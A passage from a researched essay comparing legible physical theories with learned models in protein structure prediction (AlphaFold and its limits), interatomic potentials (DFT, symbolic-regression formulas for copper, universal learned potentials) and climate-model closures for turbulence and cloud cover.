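The method becomes impractical for slower proteins. Simulating a single folding of a protein that takes a second to fold would require a run about 125 times as long as all the Anton runs put together. So for most proteins, nobody can run a simulation long enough to measure how accurate the physical theory is. By about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, a commentary on AlphaFold's success, researchers had begun to turn from physics alone to statistical methods based on evolution.

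### Learning from related sequences

AlphaFold2 starts by searching databases for related proteins. One of these databases, which the team built for the purpose, groups 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network predicts a structure from these sequences.

The related sequences go into a table with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. If two columns vary together, a pattern called co-evolution, this suggests that the residues at those positions are close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. Suppose position 20 has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one, and they touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes position 20 negative weakens the fold, unless a second mutation makes position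 80 positive. Among 1,000 related proteins, about half might be positive–negative and half negative–positive. If the positions varied independently, each of the four combinations would appear about 250 times.

The main part of the network, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks of layers. It works on two tables, the table of sequences and another with an entry for every pair of residues. Its layers use attention, which updates each entry with a weighted mix of other entries and computes the weights from the entries' contents. Every block passes information in both directions between the two tables.

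Some updates to the pair table work on triangles of residues. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. The designers arranged the updates so that the network could easily learn constraints of this kind, which any set of distances must satisfy to fit into three-dimensional space.

A second part of the network produces coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts them all at the same point, and shifts and rotates them over several rounds. Neighboring residues don't have to stay connected during these rounds, so the network can correct every region at once. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input.

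Jumper and colleagues trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results, and then on its own confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences. They gave it no formula for hydrogen bonds, but the structures it predicts contain them. A final adjustment with a conventional force field removes small violations of bond geometry but doesn't make the structure more accurate. Predicting the structure of a 384-residue chain takes about a minute on one graphics processor. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions.

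### Accuracy in blind tests

The standard test is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimentally determined structures. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the runner-up. Both figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of residues.

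AlphaFold2's leading rivals also used neural networks and evolutionary data, so the gap between AlphaFold2 and them doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a legible theory. A comparison with the Anton simulations wouldn't show this either, because the simulated proteins were small and folded fast, and the simulations' errors included the floppy ends of the chain.

In later CASPs, predictions of single proteins had little room left to improve. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report almost no improvement between 2022 and 2024, and think that most predictions already agree with experiments as closely as experimental error allows. In the terms of the completeness formula, the best predictors have roughly reached the lowest achievable error. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*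 reports that for every target in 2024, at least one entrant predicted the overall fold correctly. Of the 21 targets or parts of targets that scored below 90 out of 100, 18 came from proteins of at least 500 residues.

Learned prediction is less accurate where data are scarce. AlphaFold2's accuracy falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. Antibodies bound to their targets are hard to predict because the two molecules share no evolutionary history, so their sequences show no co-evolution. The best group in 2024 combined AlphaFold with a traditional physics-based program and still did poorly on three of eight such cases. For RNA, deep learning was no better than older methods, and both failed without a similar known structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the archive contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. RNA obeys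 the same physics as protein, so a network that had learned general physics should have predicted it better.

CASP's organisers (2026) therefore focused that year's round, CASP17, on weak areas such as immune complexes, RNA and proteins with several shapes. In *Chinese Research Team Takes Several Firsts in International Protein Structure Contest*, a Xinhua news agency report, Mao and Yang (2026) name a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin as the winner for single proteins. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects among their structures. The report gives rankings but no error figures, so it does not show whether accuracy improved.

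Developers claim that several systems released in 2026 beat AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor that also predicts how proteins bind other molecules. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* supports such claims for ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, although Tamarind has a commercial interest because it runs such models for customers. Isomorphic Labs claims its system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of proteins with small molecules attached. All of these systems are also opaque predictors.

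### What the network learned

AlphaFold2 might have learned something close to Anfinsen's free energy, or it might only recognise patterns it has seen before. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued that it had learned something like the energy. They gave AlphaFold2 a sequence without any related sequences, together with a candidate structure that could be nearly right or badly wrong. The network's confidence was a good guide to which candidates were close to the true structure. *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022), a review, reports their conclusion that AlphaFold has learned an accurate energy function and uses co-evolution to find a shape where that energy is low. Jumper and colleagues had similarly suggested that related sequences help the network find roughly the right shape but matter less for refining it.

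This ability to score candidates seems hard to get from general knowledge of proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI coding agents could predict structures on their own. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without them. They were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

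But a score that works on natural proteins may not work on altered ones, and a true energy function should work on both. Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models by changing the site where a protein binds a small molecule (*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, 2025). One test used the protein CDK2 and the molecule ATP, whose negative charges normally hold it against positively charged residues. The team replaced the residues that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction. In another test they used phenylalanine, whose bulky ring takes up space in the pocket. According to a later review, *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, AlphaFold 3 still tended to put the molecule in its original place.

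The glycine result is ambiguous. These models must give every atom a position, so they can't predict that the molecule won't bind, and the enlarged pocket may still be the best position available. The phenylalanine result is harder to explain this way, because phenylalanine now occupies the space. It counts against the view in *Beyond rigid docking*, a 2025 review, that such models have probably learned the fundamental principles of molecular interaction by training on many kinds of molecule.

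Proteins with two folds provide another test. Lymphotactin, a human immune protein, switches back and forth between two unrelated folds, so the two must have nearly equal free energies. In 2022, Devlaxmi Chakravarty and Lauren Porter ran AlphaFold2 on 98 fold-switching proteins and found that 94% of its predictions matched one known fold but not the other. AlphaFold2's confidence was moderate to high for most of the residues that switch. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) treats this as a general weakness of methods built on AlphaFold.

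Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues recovered both folds of some of these proteins by sorting the related sequences into clusters and running AlphaFold2 on each cluster separately. The sequences can therefore contain evidence of the second fold that the standard procedure misses. But a user would have to know to look for it, and a network that had learned the free energy should not need the clustering.

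The simplest reading of these results is that AlphaFold learned a good approximation to the free energy of shapes like those in the archive, and that the approximation gets worse for sequences and situations that evolution or experimenters have rarely produced. The approximation isn't a theory anyone can read, though researchers have started to study how the network works internally. *Match and Correct* (2026), for instance, describes a computation that recurs across the Evoformer's layers.

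### Pathways, mutations and motion

Jumper and colleagues trained extra output modules to show what structure the network had reached after each block. For one bacterial protein, the network reached the right shape within a few layers. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the pieces through most of its depth. There is no reason to expect the network to pass through the same stages as a real chain, even though the sequence of structures looks like a film of a protein folding.

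In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether the intermediate structures produced by AlphaFold2 and seven other programs reflect how proteins fold. The structures held some information about folding, but they predicted the type of pathway less well than simple features such as chain length, and they did not correlate with measured folding rates. Physical simulations are clearly better at showing how proteins fold, at least for small proteins.

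A mutation often changes a protein's stability, which a picture of the folded state may not show. If a mutation reduces ΔG from 5 to 2 kilocalories per mole, the number of folded molecules for each unfolded one drops from about 4,600 to 29, but the folded ones may look exactly as before. AlphaFold is trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the archive rather than to estimate ΔG. Structure prediction can also miss changes in how proteins interact. The sickle-cell mutation makes haemoglobin molecules stick to one another but hardly changes the fold of each chain, so correct predictions of both versions might not reveal the disease.

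AlphaFold's predictions can also change too much when a sequence changes slightly. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) looks for small sequence changes that alter the predicted structures of proteins connected with COVID-19, and lists shifts of up to 33 Å. Part of a shift that large can come from one section of a long chain swinging relative to another, and the real proteins' structures may not change at all.

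Newer models try to predict the range of shapes a protein takes. *JAMUN* (2024) adds random noise to the positions of the atoms, which smooths out the barriers between shapes, then simulates the noisy molecule and uses a neural network to remove the noise. It was designed for chains of a few residues. BioEmu, a Microsoft model that Sarah Lewis and colleagues published in 2025, handles whole proteins. They trained it on predicted structures from the AlphaFold database, laboratory measurements of stability and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, about 25 times as much as the Anton study produced. Lewis and colleagues report errors in free energy of about one kilocalorie per mole. An error of that size changes the predicted ratio between two shapes about fivefold, which is accurate enough to identify the main shapes but rough for judging the effect of a mild mutation.

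Independent tests have been less encouraging so far. At CASP16, predictions of alternative shapes were generally poor unless a similar structure was already known, though there were few targets. BioEmu generates each structure separately, so it can estimate how often a shape occurs but not how long a protein takes to reach it or which shapes it passes through on the way. To learn about the timing and path, researchers still have to simulate the atoms' motion step by step, using the same force fields that produced much of BioEmu's training data.

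## Force fields, quantum calculations and learned interatomic potentials

The force fields used in protein simulations are examples of interatomic potentials, functions that take the positions of atoms and return their energy. The force on an atom in any direction is the rate at which that energy falls as the atom moves that way, so one function gives a simulation both the energy and the forces. Researchers can calculate the energy with a formula based on physical reasoning, with a quantum calculation at every step, or with a model trained to imitate the quantum calculation. All three methods predict the same quantities for the same atoms, so researchers can test more directly in materials than in proteins how much accuracy is lost by using a legible theory.

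### Formulas for the energy

The Lennard-Jones potential gives the energy of two atoms a distance r apart.

V(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

The first term makes atoms repel when they are very close, and the second makes them attract at longer range. The constant ε is the depth of the energy well, which measures how strongly the atoms bind. The constant σ is the distance at which the energy is zero, roughly the atom's diameter. *Fast, accurate, and transferable many-body interatomic potentials by symbolic regression* (Hernandez, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) used constants for argon equivalent to σ = 3.35 Å and ε = 0.0123 electronvolts (eV). At a separation of 4 Å, σ/r is 0.8375, so the energy is 4 × 0.0123 × (0.119 − 0.345), or about −0.011 eV, and the atoms attract. At 3 Å, the energy is +0.09 eV and they repel.

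Adding up the energies of pairs of atoms works less well for metals, whose atoms share electrons. The embedded atom method therefore includes a term that depends on how crowded an atom's surroundings are. In the Sutton–Chen version for copper, each sum runs over an atom's neighbours.

energy of an atom = Σ 644.52/r⁹ − √(Σ 527.62/r⁶)

Because of the square root, the attraction from 12 neighbours at the same distance is only about 3.5 times the attraction from one. A reader can infer that a surface atom, which has fewer neighbours, binds to each of them more tightly.

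### Density functional theory

The Schrödinger equation, which fits on one line, governs all of this. Its solution, the wavefunction, depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. A copper atom has 29 electrons, whose positions take 87 coordinates to describe, so a table of the wavefunction at ten values of each coordinate would have 10⁸⁷ entries.

Density functional theory (DFT) uses the density of electrons instead of the wavefunction to calculate energy. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy depends only on this density, which is a function of three spatial coordinates however many electrons there are. In the usual form of the theory, the energy is the sum of four terms.

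energy = kinetic energy of independent electrons + attraction to the nuclei + repulsion within the electron cloud + exchange–correlation energy

Physicists can calculate the first three. The last covers everything the others leave out, including how electrons avoid one another. Nobody knows its exact form, so every practical calculation approximates it.

DFT is legible and works for most kinds of matter, but it takes a lot of computation. Zuo, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Performance and Cost Assessment of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, note that the computation grows at least as the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the system multiplies it by at least eight. This limits DFT simulations to about 1,000 atoms and a few hundred picoseconds. The computation for an interatomic potential grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

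### Learning from quantum calculations

Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello introduced the standard design for neural-network potentials in 2007. The total energy is a sum of contributions from individual atoms, and a network calculates each contribution from the atom's surroundings within a cutoff distance, about 4 Å for copper. The network receives these surroundings as a list of "symmetry functions" rather than as raw coordinates.

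G = Σ e^(−η(r − r_s)²) × ½[cos(πr/r_c) + 1]

The sum runs over the neighbours closer than the cutoff r_c. The exponential is largest for neighbours near the distance r_s, and η sets how narrow that range is. The cosine factor falls smoothly to zero at the cutoff, so the energy doesn't jump when an atom crosses it. Other symmetry functions include the angles between neighbours. Rotating the material doesn't change distances or angles, and relabelling identical atoms doesn't change a sum, so neither can change the network's predicted energy. Developers then adjust the network until its energies and forces match DFT on a set of example structures.

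Zuo and colleagues tested four families of learned potential on six elements, using only a few hundred training structures per element. All four had far smaller errors in energy and force than the best available classical formulas. The comparison somewhat favors the learned potentials, since other researchers had fitted the formulas earlier and to different data. For copper and nickel, *Quantum-Accurate Spectral Neighbor Analysis Potential Models* (2018) reports only a modest improvement over good embedded-atom potentials.

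### Short formulas for copper

Hernandez and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using symbolic regression to search for new formulas. Their program built formulas from arithmetic, powers, distances between atoms and sums over neighbours. They first tested it on data generated from the Lennard-Jones and Sutton–Chen formulas, and it recovered the form of both, so the search could find short potentials of this kind when they existed.

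The team then searched for formulas using 75 snapshots, each of 32 atoms, from DFT calculations on solid and liquid copper. They scored each formula on its combined errors in energy, force and stress, on a scale where a perfect formula gets 0 and always predicting the average gets 1,000. The best formula with 8 nodes scored 105, one with 15 nodes scored 8.2, and one with 28 nodes scored 4.7. Short formulas therefore achieved most of the improvement, as one would expect if copper has a compact effective theory. The atoms' positions fully determine the DFT energy, so the best achievable score is close to 0 and both longer formulas are over 99% complete.

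Hernandez and colleagues named two of their formulas GP1 and GP2. This is GP1, with r in ångströms:

energy of an atom = Σ(r^(10.21 − 5.47r) − 0.21^r) f(r) + 0.97 / Σ 0.33^r f(r)

The factor f(r) gradually reduces each interaction to zero between 3 and 5 Å. The formula resembles the embedded atom method because it combines a sum over pairs with a crowding term, but that term is a reciprocal instead of a square root. Nobody instructed the program to produce either feature.

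The next table compares these formulas with an earlier neural network for copper and two learned potentials, GAP and tabGAP, from *Fast and accurate machine-learned interatomic potentials for large-scale simulations* (Fellman, Byggmästar and colleagues, 2024). GAP predicts energies from the similarity between an atom's surroundings and stored examples. TabGAP uses simpler descriptions of the surroundings, so a computer can calculate its terms in advance and look them up. A millielectronvolt (meV) is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and a microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

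| Copper potential | Fitted numbers | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV per Å) | Time per atom per step (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP1 | 5 | 3.5 | 75 | 2.1 |
| GP2 | 8 | 2.7 | 60 | 3.5 |
| Neural network | 2,521 | 2.2 | 56 | – |
| TabGAP | about 740 | 1.1 solid, 2.0 liquid | 15 solid, 30 liquid | 29 |
| GAP | about 2,020 | 0.8 solid, 3.0 liquid | 15 solid, 60 liquid | 3,700 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Each group tested on its own data, and the neural network's data included tens of thousands of surfaces and clusters, which are harder to predict than bulk metal. The first three rows give mean absolute errors, while the tabGAP and GAP rows give root-mean-square errors, which are never smaller than mean absolute errors on the same data. The table therefore slightly understates the advantage of tabGAP and GAP. The timings also come from different processors.

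Even so, a formula with eight constants seems to lose little accuracy for ordinary copper, coming within about 2 meV per atom of the learned potentials. Its force errors are two to four times those of tabGAP, but it runs roughly ten times as fast. It might be a reasonable choice for simulating a billion atoms, though someone who needs precise forces would choose tabGAP.

The formulas also predicted properties they had not been fitted to. GP1 underestimated the energies of three common copper surfaces by 1% to 8%, and GP2 by 10% to 14%, though neither was fitted to data that included surfaces. Comparable embedded-atom potentials were about 40% to 50% too low. The neural network, whose training data did include surfaces, was within 1.5%. GP2 was more accurate than the network on the energy needed to remove one atom from the crystal, with an error of 2 meV compared with 146 meV. It was also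 more accurate on the metal's stiffness, but Hernandez and colleagues had used stiffness to choose it.

GP1 is easier to write down than to understand. A physicist can see which part repels and which part binds, but r^(10.21 − 5.47r) is not a familiar expression. Hernandez and Mueller say in a follow-up paper, *Generalizability of Functional Forms for Interatomic Potential Models Discovered by Symbolic Regression* (2022), that it is not yet clear how such forms reflect the underlying physics.

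### Other metals and alloys

Hernandez and Mueller kept the forms of the copper formulas and refitted the constants for seven other metals with the same crystal structure. The formulas worked well for silver, nickel and palladium, which are close to copper in the periodic table. They were much less accurate for platinum, rhodium and iridium, and new searches for each metal did not solve the problem, probably because the program could use only distances, while bonding in those metals also depends on angles. Even so, the formulas were on average more accurate than about half of the published embedded-atom potentials, with about a tenth as many nodes.

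The new formulas agreed with experiments better than DFT did on one property, the energy needed to remove an atom. They differed from the nearest measured value by 63 meV on average, compared with 214 meV for DFT. DFT probably makes errors at surfaces, including the inner surface around a missing atom. The formulas could not learn those errors because their training data had no surfaces or missing atoms. A neural network trained on the same data might have had the same advantage.

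Alloys are harder to describe with a short formula than pure metals. If the elements are chemically similar, one formula may work with different constants for each element. Otherwise the formula needs a separate branch for each element and soon becomes long. The 2018 paper on copper and nickel also covered nickel-molybdenum mixtures, where the embedded-atom formula made very large errors and got even the qualitative behaviour wrong. The learned potential reproduced the high-temperature phases seen in experiments, but it took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

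In *Physically Interpretable Interatomic Potentials via Symbolic Regression and Reinforcement Learning*, Varughese, Loeffler and colleagues (2025) returned to copper rather than a harder material, but included highly disordered arrangements. Near equilibrium, their first formula had an energy error of 4.8 meV per atom, compared with 38.8 for Sutton–Chen. Far from equilibrium, a longer formula cut the force error from about 1,115 to 684 meV per Å, still about ten times the error Hernandez and colleagues reported for ordinary solid and liquid copper. The comparison with Sutton–Chen also favours the new formulas because Sutton–Chen's constants were fitted to copper near equilibrium.

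### Potentials for most of the periodic table

Developers of learned potentials now aim to cover most elements with a single model. Matbench Discovery ranks such models by how well they identify stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing materials with the same overall composition has a lower DFT energy. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark, present the models as filters that select promising crystals for full DFT calculations.

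Progress has been fast. M3GNet (2022) was correct for 44% of the crystals it predicted to be stable, and its average energy error was 75 meV per atom. For DPA-4.1-Max, the leading model in late 2026, the figures were 93% and 17 meV. MACE-MP-0 (2023) and Orb v3 (2025) had errors of 57 and 24 meV. NCCR MARVEL's *A new reference model for machine-learning–driven materials discovery* (2026) reported in February that PET-OAM-XL ranked first, but by late 2026 it was eighth. Meta's UMA models, described in *UMA* (2025), have errors of 18 to 20 meV on the same test and also handle molecules and catalysts. The largest has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million at a time.

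More training data has reduced error even when the model stayed about the same size. One version of eSEN, a 30-million-parameter model, had an error of 33 meV after training on 1.6 million structures, while another trained on 113 million had an error of 18 meV. Larger models often do better too, but DPA-4.1-Air reaches 19 meV with 5 million parameters. The smallest of the 49 ranked models has 228,000 parameters, so the ranking doesn't show how well a short formula would do.

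All these errors are relative to DFT. A model could match DFT perfectly and still disagree with experiments wherever DFT does.

### Soft forces and unstable simulations

*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) found that three early general-purpose potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, all predicted materials to be too soft, underestimating forces and energies at surfaces, around defects and in other high-energy arrangements. Their average errors did not reveal this fault. Most of their training examples were close to equilibrium, where the energy changes little, so they underestimated how steeply it rises further from equilibrium.

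A spring is a simple example of how systematic such an error can be. A spring stretched by x has energy ½kx², so if a model underestimates k by 20%, every force and stretching energy it predicts is 20% too low. One measurement away from the resting position is enough to correct k and therefore all the other predictions. The potentials behaved similarly, and further training on a single additional data point removed much of the error.

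Other potentials were unreliable because they predicted forces directly instead of calculating them from the energy. The forces may then be inconsistent with any energy function, so an atom that moves round a closed loop can return with more energy than it had at the start. Over a long simulation the material can heat up for no physical reason. This problem may not be apparent from a test of how well a model identifies stable crystals. In the Matbench Discovery ranking, eqV2 M, which predicts forces directly, and eSEN, which calculates them from the energy, are almost equally good at that task. But when they predict how atomic vibrations conduct heat, eqV2 M has an error score of 1.77 and eSEN has 0.17. Orb switched from predicting forces directly to calculating them from the energy between versions 2 and 3, and its error score fell from 1.73 to 0.21.

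The reliability of general-purpose potentials still varied widely in 2025. *UniFFBench* (2025) compared them with experimental measurements and found that the slowest took about four times as long per step as the fastest. When it also accounted for simulations that failed to finish, the gap in practical efficiency was more than 53-fold.

Atoms that come very close together cause another problem, because ordinary training data contain few examples of them. To simulate radiation damage, Fellman and colleagues added a fixed formula for short-range repulsion and used the learned part for the rest.

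### Learning one term of a theory

Microsoft's Skala uses a neural network to replace only the exchange–correlation term of DFT, whereas a learned potential replaces the whole quantum calculation. Luise, Huang and Vogels (2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*) trained the network on results from more accurate but much slower wavefunction methods. The other three terms keep their usual equations, and the calculation still produces an electron density that a chemist can examine.

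Skala has an error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole on GMTKN55, a standard collection of problems in main-group chemistry. Luise and colleagues report that this is lower than the error of the leading hybrid functionals, which are hand-designed approximations that take more computation. It is still large for some purposes, such as predicting the ratio between two forms of a molecule, where an error of that size would change the predicted ratio more than a hundredfold at room temperature.

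Only one term becomes less legible, and it was already the least understood part of the theory. Researchers had approximated it with increasingly elaborate formulas. The saving in computation is also limited, because every calculation must still solve the DFT equations. Skala began with molecules, and *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) extends it to solids and liquids.

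### From a short equation to a short potential

The Schrödinger equation is short because it only states a condition that the electrons' wavefunction must satisfy. A potential must give the resulting energy for every arrangement of the atoms, and nobody has found a general way to write that energy down without doing most of the calculation.

Potentials with short formulas work where the electrons behave simply. In argon, the electrons stay bound to their own atoms, so a sum over pairs of atoms is a good approximation. In copper, the outer electrons spread out fairly evenly, so knowing how densely other atoms surround an atom is nearly enough to calculate its energy. In silicon, the bonds point in particular directions, so the formula has to include angles. These are different effective theories, and a general potential would have to reproduce all of them and also cover intermediate kinds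 of bonding.

The number of constants also grows quickly with the number of elements. Ninety elements form 4,095 possible pairs and 125,580 possible triples, counting those that repeat an element. A formula for angles with just one constant per triple would need more than 100,000 numbers, although its form might fit on one line. It could need far fewer if a few properties of each element, such as its size and how strongly it attracts electrons, determined the constants. The searches by Hernandez and Mueller covered one element at a time and left out angles, so they don't show whether a few properties would be enough.

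## Equations and neural networks for clouds, turbulence and weather

Physicists know the full equations of fluid flow, but weather and climate models still have a gap like the unknown term in density functional theory. A computer can only apply the equations to averages over large boxes of air or water, and averaging leaves terms that depend on the motion inside each box. Researchers have tried both short formulas and neural networks for these terms, sometimes on the same data. Weather forecasters have also trained networks that predict the whole atmosphere without solving the equations.

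### The closure problem

Climate models that run for decades usually divide the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 km wide. If the wind rises steadily from 2 metres per second on one side of a cell to 6 on the other, its average is 4. But wind carries its own momentum, so the fluid equations contain products of velocities, and the model needs the average of the squared wind, which is 17.33. It can only calculate the square of the average, which is 16. The missing 1.33 depends on how the wind varies inside the cell.

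For any two components of the velocity, uᵢ and uⱼ, the missing term is the subgrid stress.

τᵢⱼ = ⟨uᵢuⱼ⟩ − ⟨uᵢ⟩⟨uⱼ⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over the cell. The model tracks ⟨uᵢ⟩ and ⟨uⱼ⟩ but not ⟨uᵢuⱼ⟩. An equation for ⟨uᵢuⱼ⟩ would contain averages of three velocities, and the equation for those would contain averages of four. At some point the modeller has to end the chain with an approximation, called a closure.

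Joseph Smagorinsky proposed one of the most widely used closures in 1963.

τᵢⱼ = −2νSᵢⱼ, where ν = (CΔ)² √(2 Σ SᵢⱼSᵢⱼ)

Here Sᵢⱼ measures how quickly the average flow stretches and shears, Δ is the width of the region being averaged, and C is a constant, often set to 0.17. The formula treats the small eddies as extra viscosity. A reader can see that this viscosity is greatest where the flow shears most strongly, and that doubling Δ quadruples it if the shear stays the same. But viscosity only drains energy from the large-scale flow, whereas real eddies sometimes return energy to it, which is called backscatter. Researchers can calculate the true stress from simulations fine enough to include the small eddies. *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data* (Jakhar, Guan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the stress predicted by closures based on extra viscosity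 usually has a correlation below 0.5 with the true stress.

### A short formula for cloud cover

Clouds are often smaller than a cell too, so a climate model needs a closure for cloud cover, the share of a cell's area that clouds fill. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, looked for one in global simulations with cells 2.5 km wide, fine enough to show individual storms. The simulations covered 40 days from August 2016 and 40 from January 2020. The team averaged the results over cells about 80 km wide, each containing roughly 1,000 of the small ones. A small cell counted as cloudy if it held more than one milligram of cloud water or ice per kilogram of air.

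A closure could draw on 24 inputs: wind speed, temperature, pressure, specific humidity, relative humidity, cloud water and cloud ice; the first and second derivatives of those seven with height; and altitude, surface pressure and the share of land. Grundner and colleagues trained neural networks on a growing set of these inputs, each time adding the one that improved accuracy most. The first five inputs added were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature, and the rate at which relative humidity changes with height.

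PySR and a similar program, GP-GOMEA, then produced about 600 formulas. The team looked for accurate, readable formulas that mostly met seven physical requirements. Cloud cover has to lie between 0% and 100%, and to be zero where there is no cloud water or ice. It should not fall when relative humidity, cloud water or cloud ice increases, and it should not rise with temperature. It should also change smoothly.

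With its coefficients rounded, the formula they chose is:

cloud cover = 0.44 + 1.16h − 0.0145t + 2.03h² + 0.00066t²h + 0.2g²(g + 3) − 1/(w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06)

In the formula, h is relative humidity minus 0.6025, t is temperature minus 257 kelvin, g is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height, and w and i are cloud water and cloud ice in milligrams per kilogram. The model replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1, and sets cloud cover to 0 where there is no cloud water or ice. The formula has 11 adjustable numbers when the inputs are rescaled for the search, and 10 in these physical units.

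In air at 257 kelvin with 80% relative humidity, 10 milligrams of cloud water and no ice, the formula gives a cloud cover of about 65% if humidity doesn't vary with height. If relative humidity drops by 10 percentage points over 100 metres, g is −1 and the formula adds 0.4, which makes the cell overcast. A drop like this often occurs at the top of marine stratocumulus, the thin sheets of low cloud that cover large areas of cool ocean. Climate models have long produced too little of this cloud. Grundner and colleagues trained networks and learned from them that the change in humidity with height mattered, then used the formula to work out why, much as Breiman had advised.

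In some dry conditions, the formula also wrongly predicted more cloud as humidity fell. Grundner and colleagues found where this happened by setting a derivative to zero, and fixed it with a lower limit on humidity that affected about 1% of samples and did not reduce the formula's accuracy. The 24-input network made the same error at relative humidities above 95%, and they thought a similar fix would be difficult for the network.

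### How much accuracy the formula loses

The next table compares the formula with other models on simulation data that the team held back from training. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, and R² is the share of the variation in cloud cover that a model explains. Grundner and colleagues report R² for the formula and the five-input network, and the mean squared error for every model except that network. The other figures are calculated from the variance that these reported values imply, about 1,730.

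| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error (percentage points) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear model | 250.43 | 15.8 | 0.86 |
| Best polynomial | 190.78 | 13.8 | 0.89 |
| Chosen formula, 5 inputs | 103.95 | 10.2 | 0.94 |
| Neural network, 5 inputs | about 66 | 8.1 | 0.962 |
| Neural network, 10 inputs | 34.64 | 5.9 | 0.98 |
| Neural network, 24 inputs | 30.51 | 5.5 | 0.98 |

The formula, with an R² of 0.94, leaves 6% of the variation in cloud cover unexplained, while the 24-input network, with an R² of about 0.98, leaves less than 2%. The formula's mean squared error is about 3.4 times the network's. By the completeness formula, the cloud-cover formula is about 96% complete if the naive guess is the average cloud cover and the 24-input network stands in for the best achievable predictor.

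In absolute terms, about half of this gap comes from the form of the equation and half from its smaller number of inputs. The five-input network uses the same inputs as the formula, so the difference between their squared errors, about 38, is due to the equation's form. The remaining 35 or so comes from leaving out the other 19 inputs. In proportional terms, the form raises the squared error by a factor of about 1.6, and the missing inputs raise it by a factor of about 2.2.

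The accuracy lost to missing inputs may not be due to legibility. PySR used only five or six inputs however many the team supplied, so there might be a readable formula with more inputs that it could not find. The loss due to the formula's form seems harder to avoid, because a network beat the formula using only four of its five inputs. Longer formulas, though still far smaller than the 24-input network with its roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers, did not help much. One with 19 adjustable numbers had an error of 104.26, and a set of four separate formulas for different kinds of cloud, with 33 in total, had an error of about 113.

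Beucler, Grundner and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value*, say that the formula rivals deep learning. That is fair if the comparison is with the older closures, since even linear models beat two of the three tested, but it is less fair to a user who needs the lowest error. The team also studied two problems that may suit short formulas less well. Predicting how sunlight passes through several layers of cloud requires a model to carry information both up and down the column of air. Knowing how storms are arranged within the grid cell helps to predict tropical rainfall.

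### The cloud formula on other data and in a climate model

Grundner and colleagues next applied the models to ERA5, a record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physical model. All the models did badly at first, with an R² below 0.15, partly because amounts of cloud water and ice differ between the two data sets. The team then retuned each model on a small sample of ERA5. When that sample was a single column of air at a single moment, the formula's median error fell to 148, compared with 200 for the best networks.

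Having few adjustable numbers gave the formula a lead only while data were scarce. Once the sample covered a year, networks with five and six inputs had errors about 35 lower than the formula's. With 100 columns over the whole period, the models ranked in the same order as on the original simulations.

A closure also has to work inside a climate model, where its predictions affect the radiation and the weather, which then change its inputs. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, put the formula into the atmospheric part of ICON, a German climate model. At first the simulated radiation was far from observations. Modellers often adjust one closure to compensate for errors in another, so replacing one can expose errors elsewhere. The team therefore retuned 24 parameters automatically, starting with two-day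 simulations and working up to a year.

In a simulation of 1979 to 1999, the new version's global error in cloud cover was 15.4% lower than that of the original ICON after similar tuning. The error was 75.8% lower over the Southern Ocean and about 50% lower off Chile and Peru, all regions with a lot of low marine cloud. Over Canada and Greenland, where ICON already had too much cloud, the formula added more. The error in reflected sunlight fell by only 0.11 watts per square metre, compared with 0.55 from automatic tuning of the original model.

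In these results, the formula improves on the older closure in a working climate model, and Grundner and colleagues say it adds no computation. They did not run any of the networks in ICON under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show how much of the networks' accuracy advantage would have remained there.

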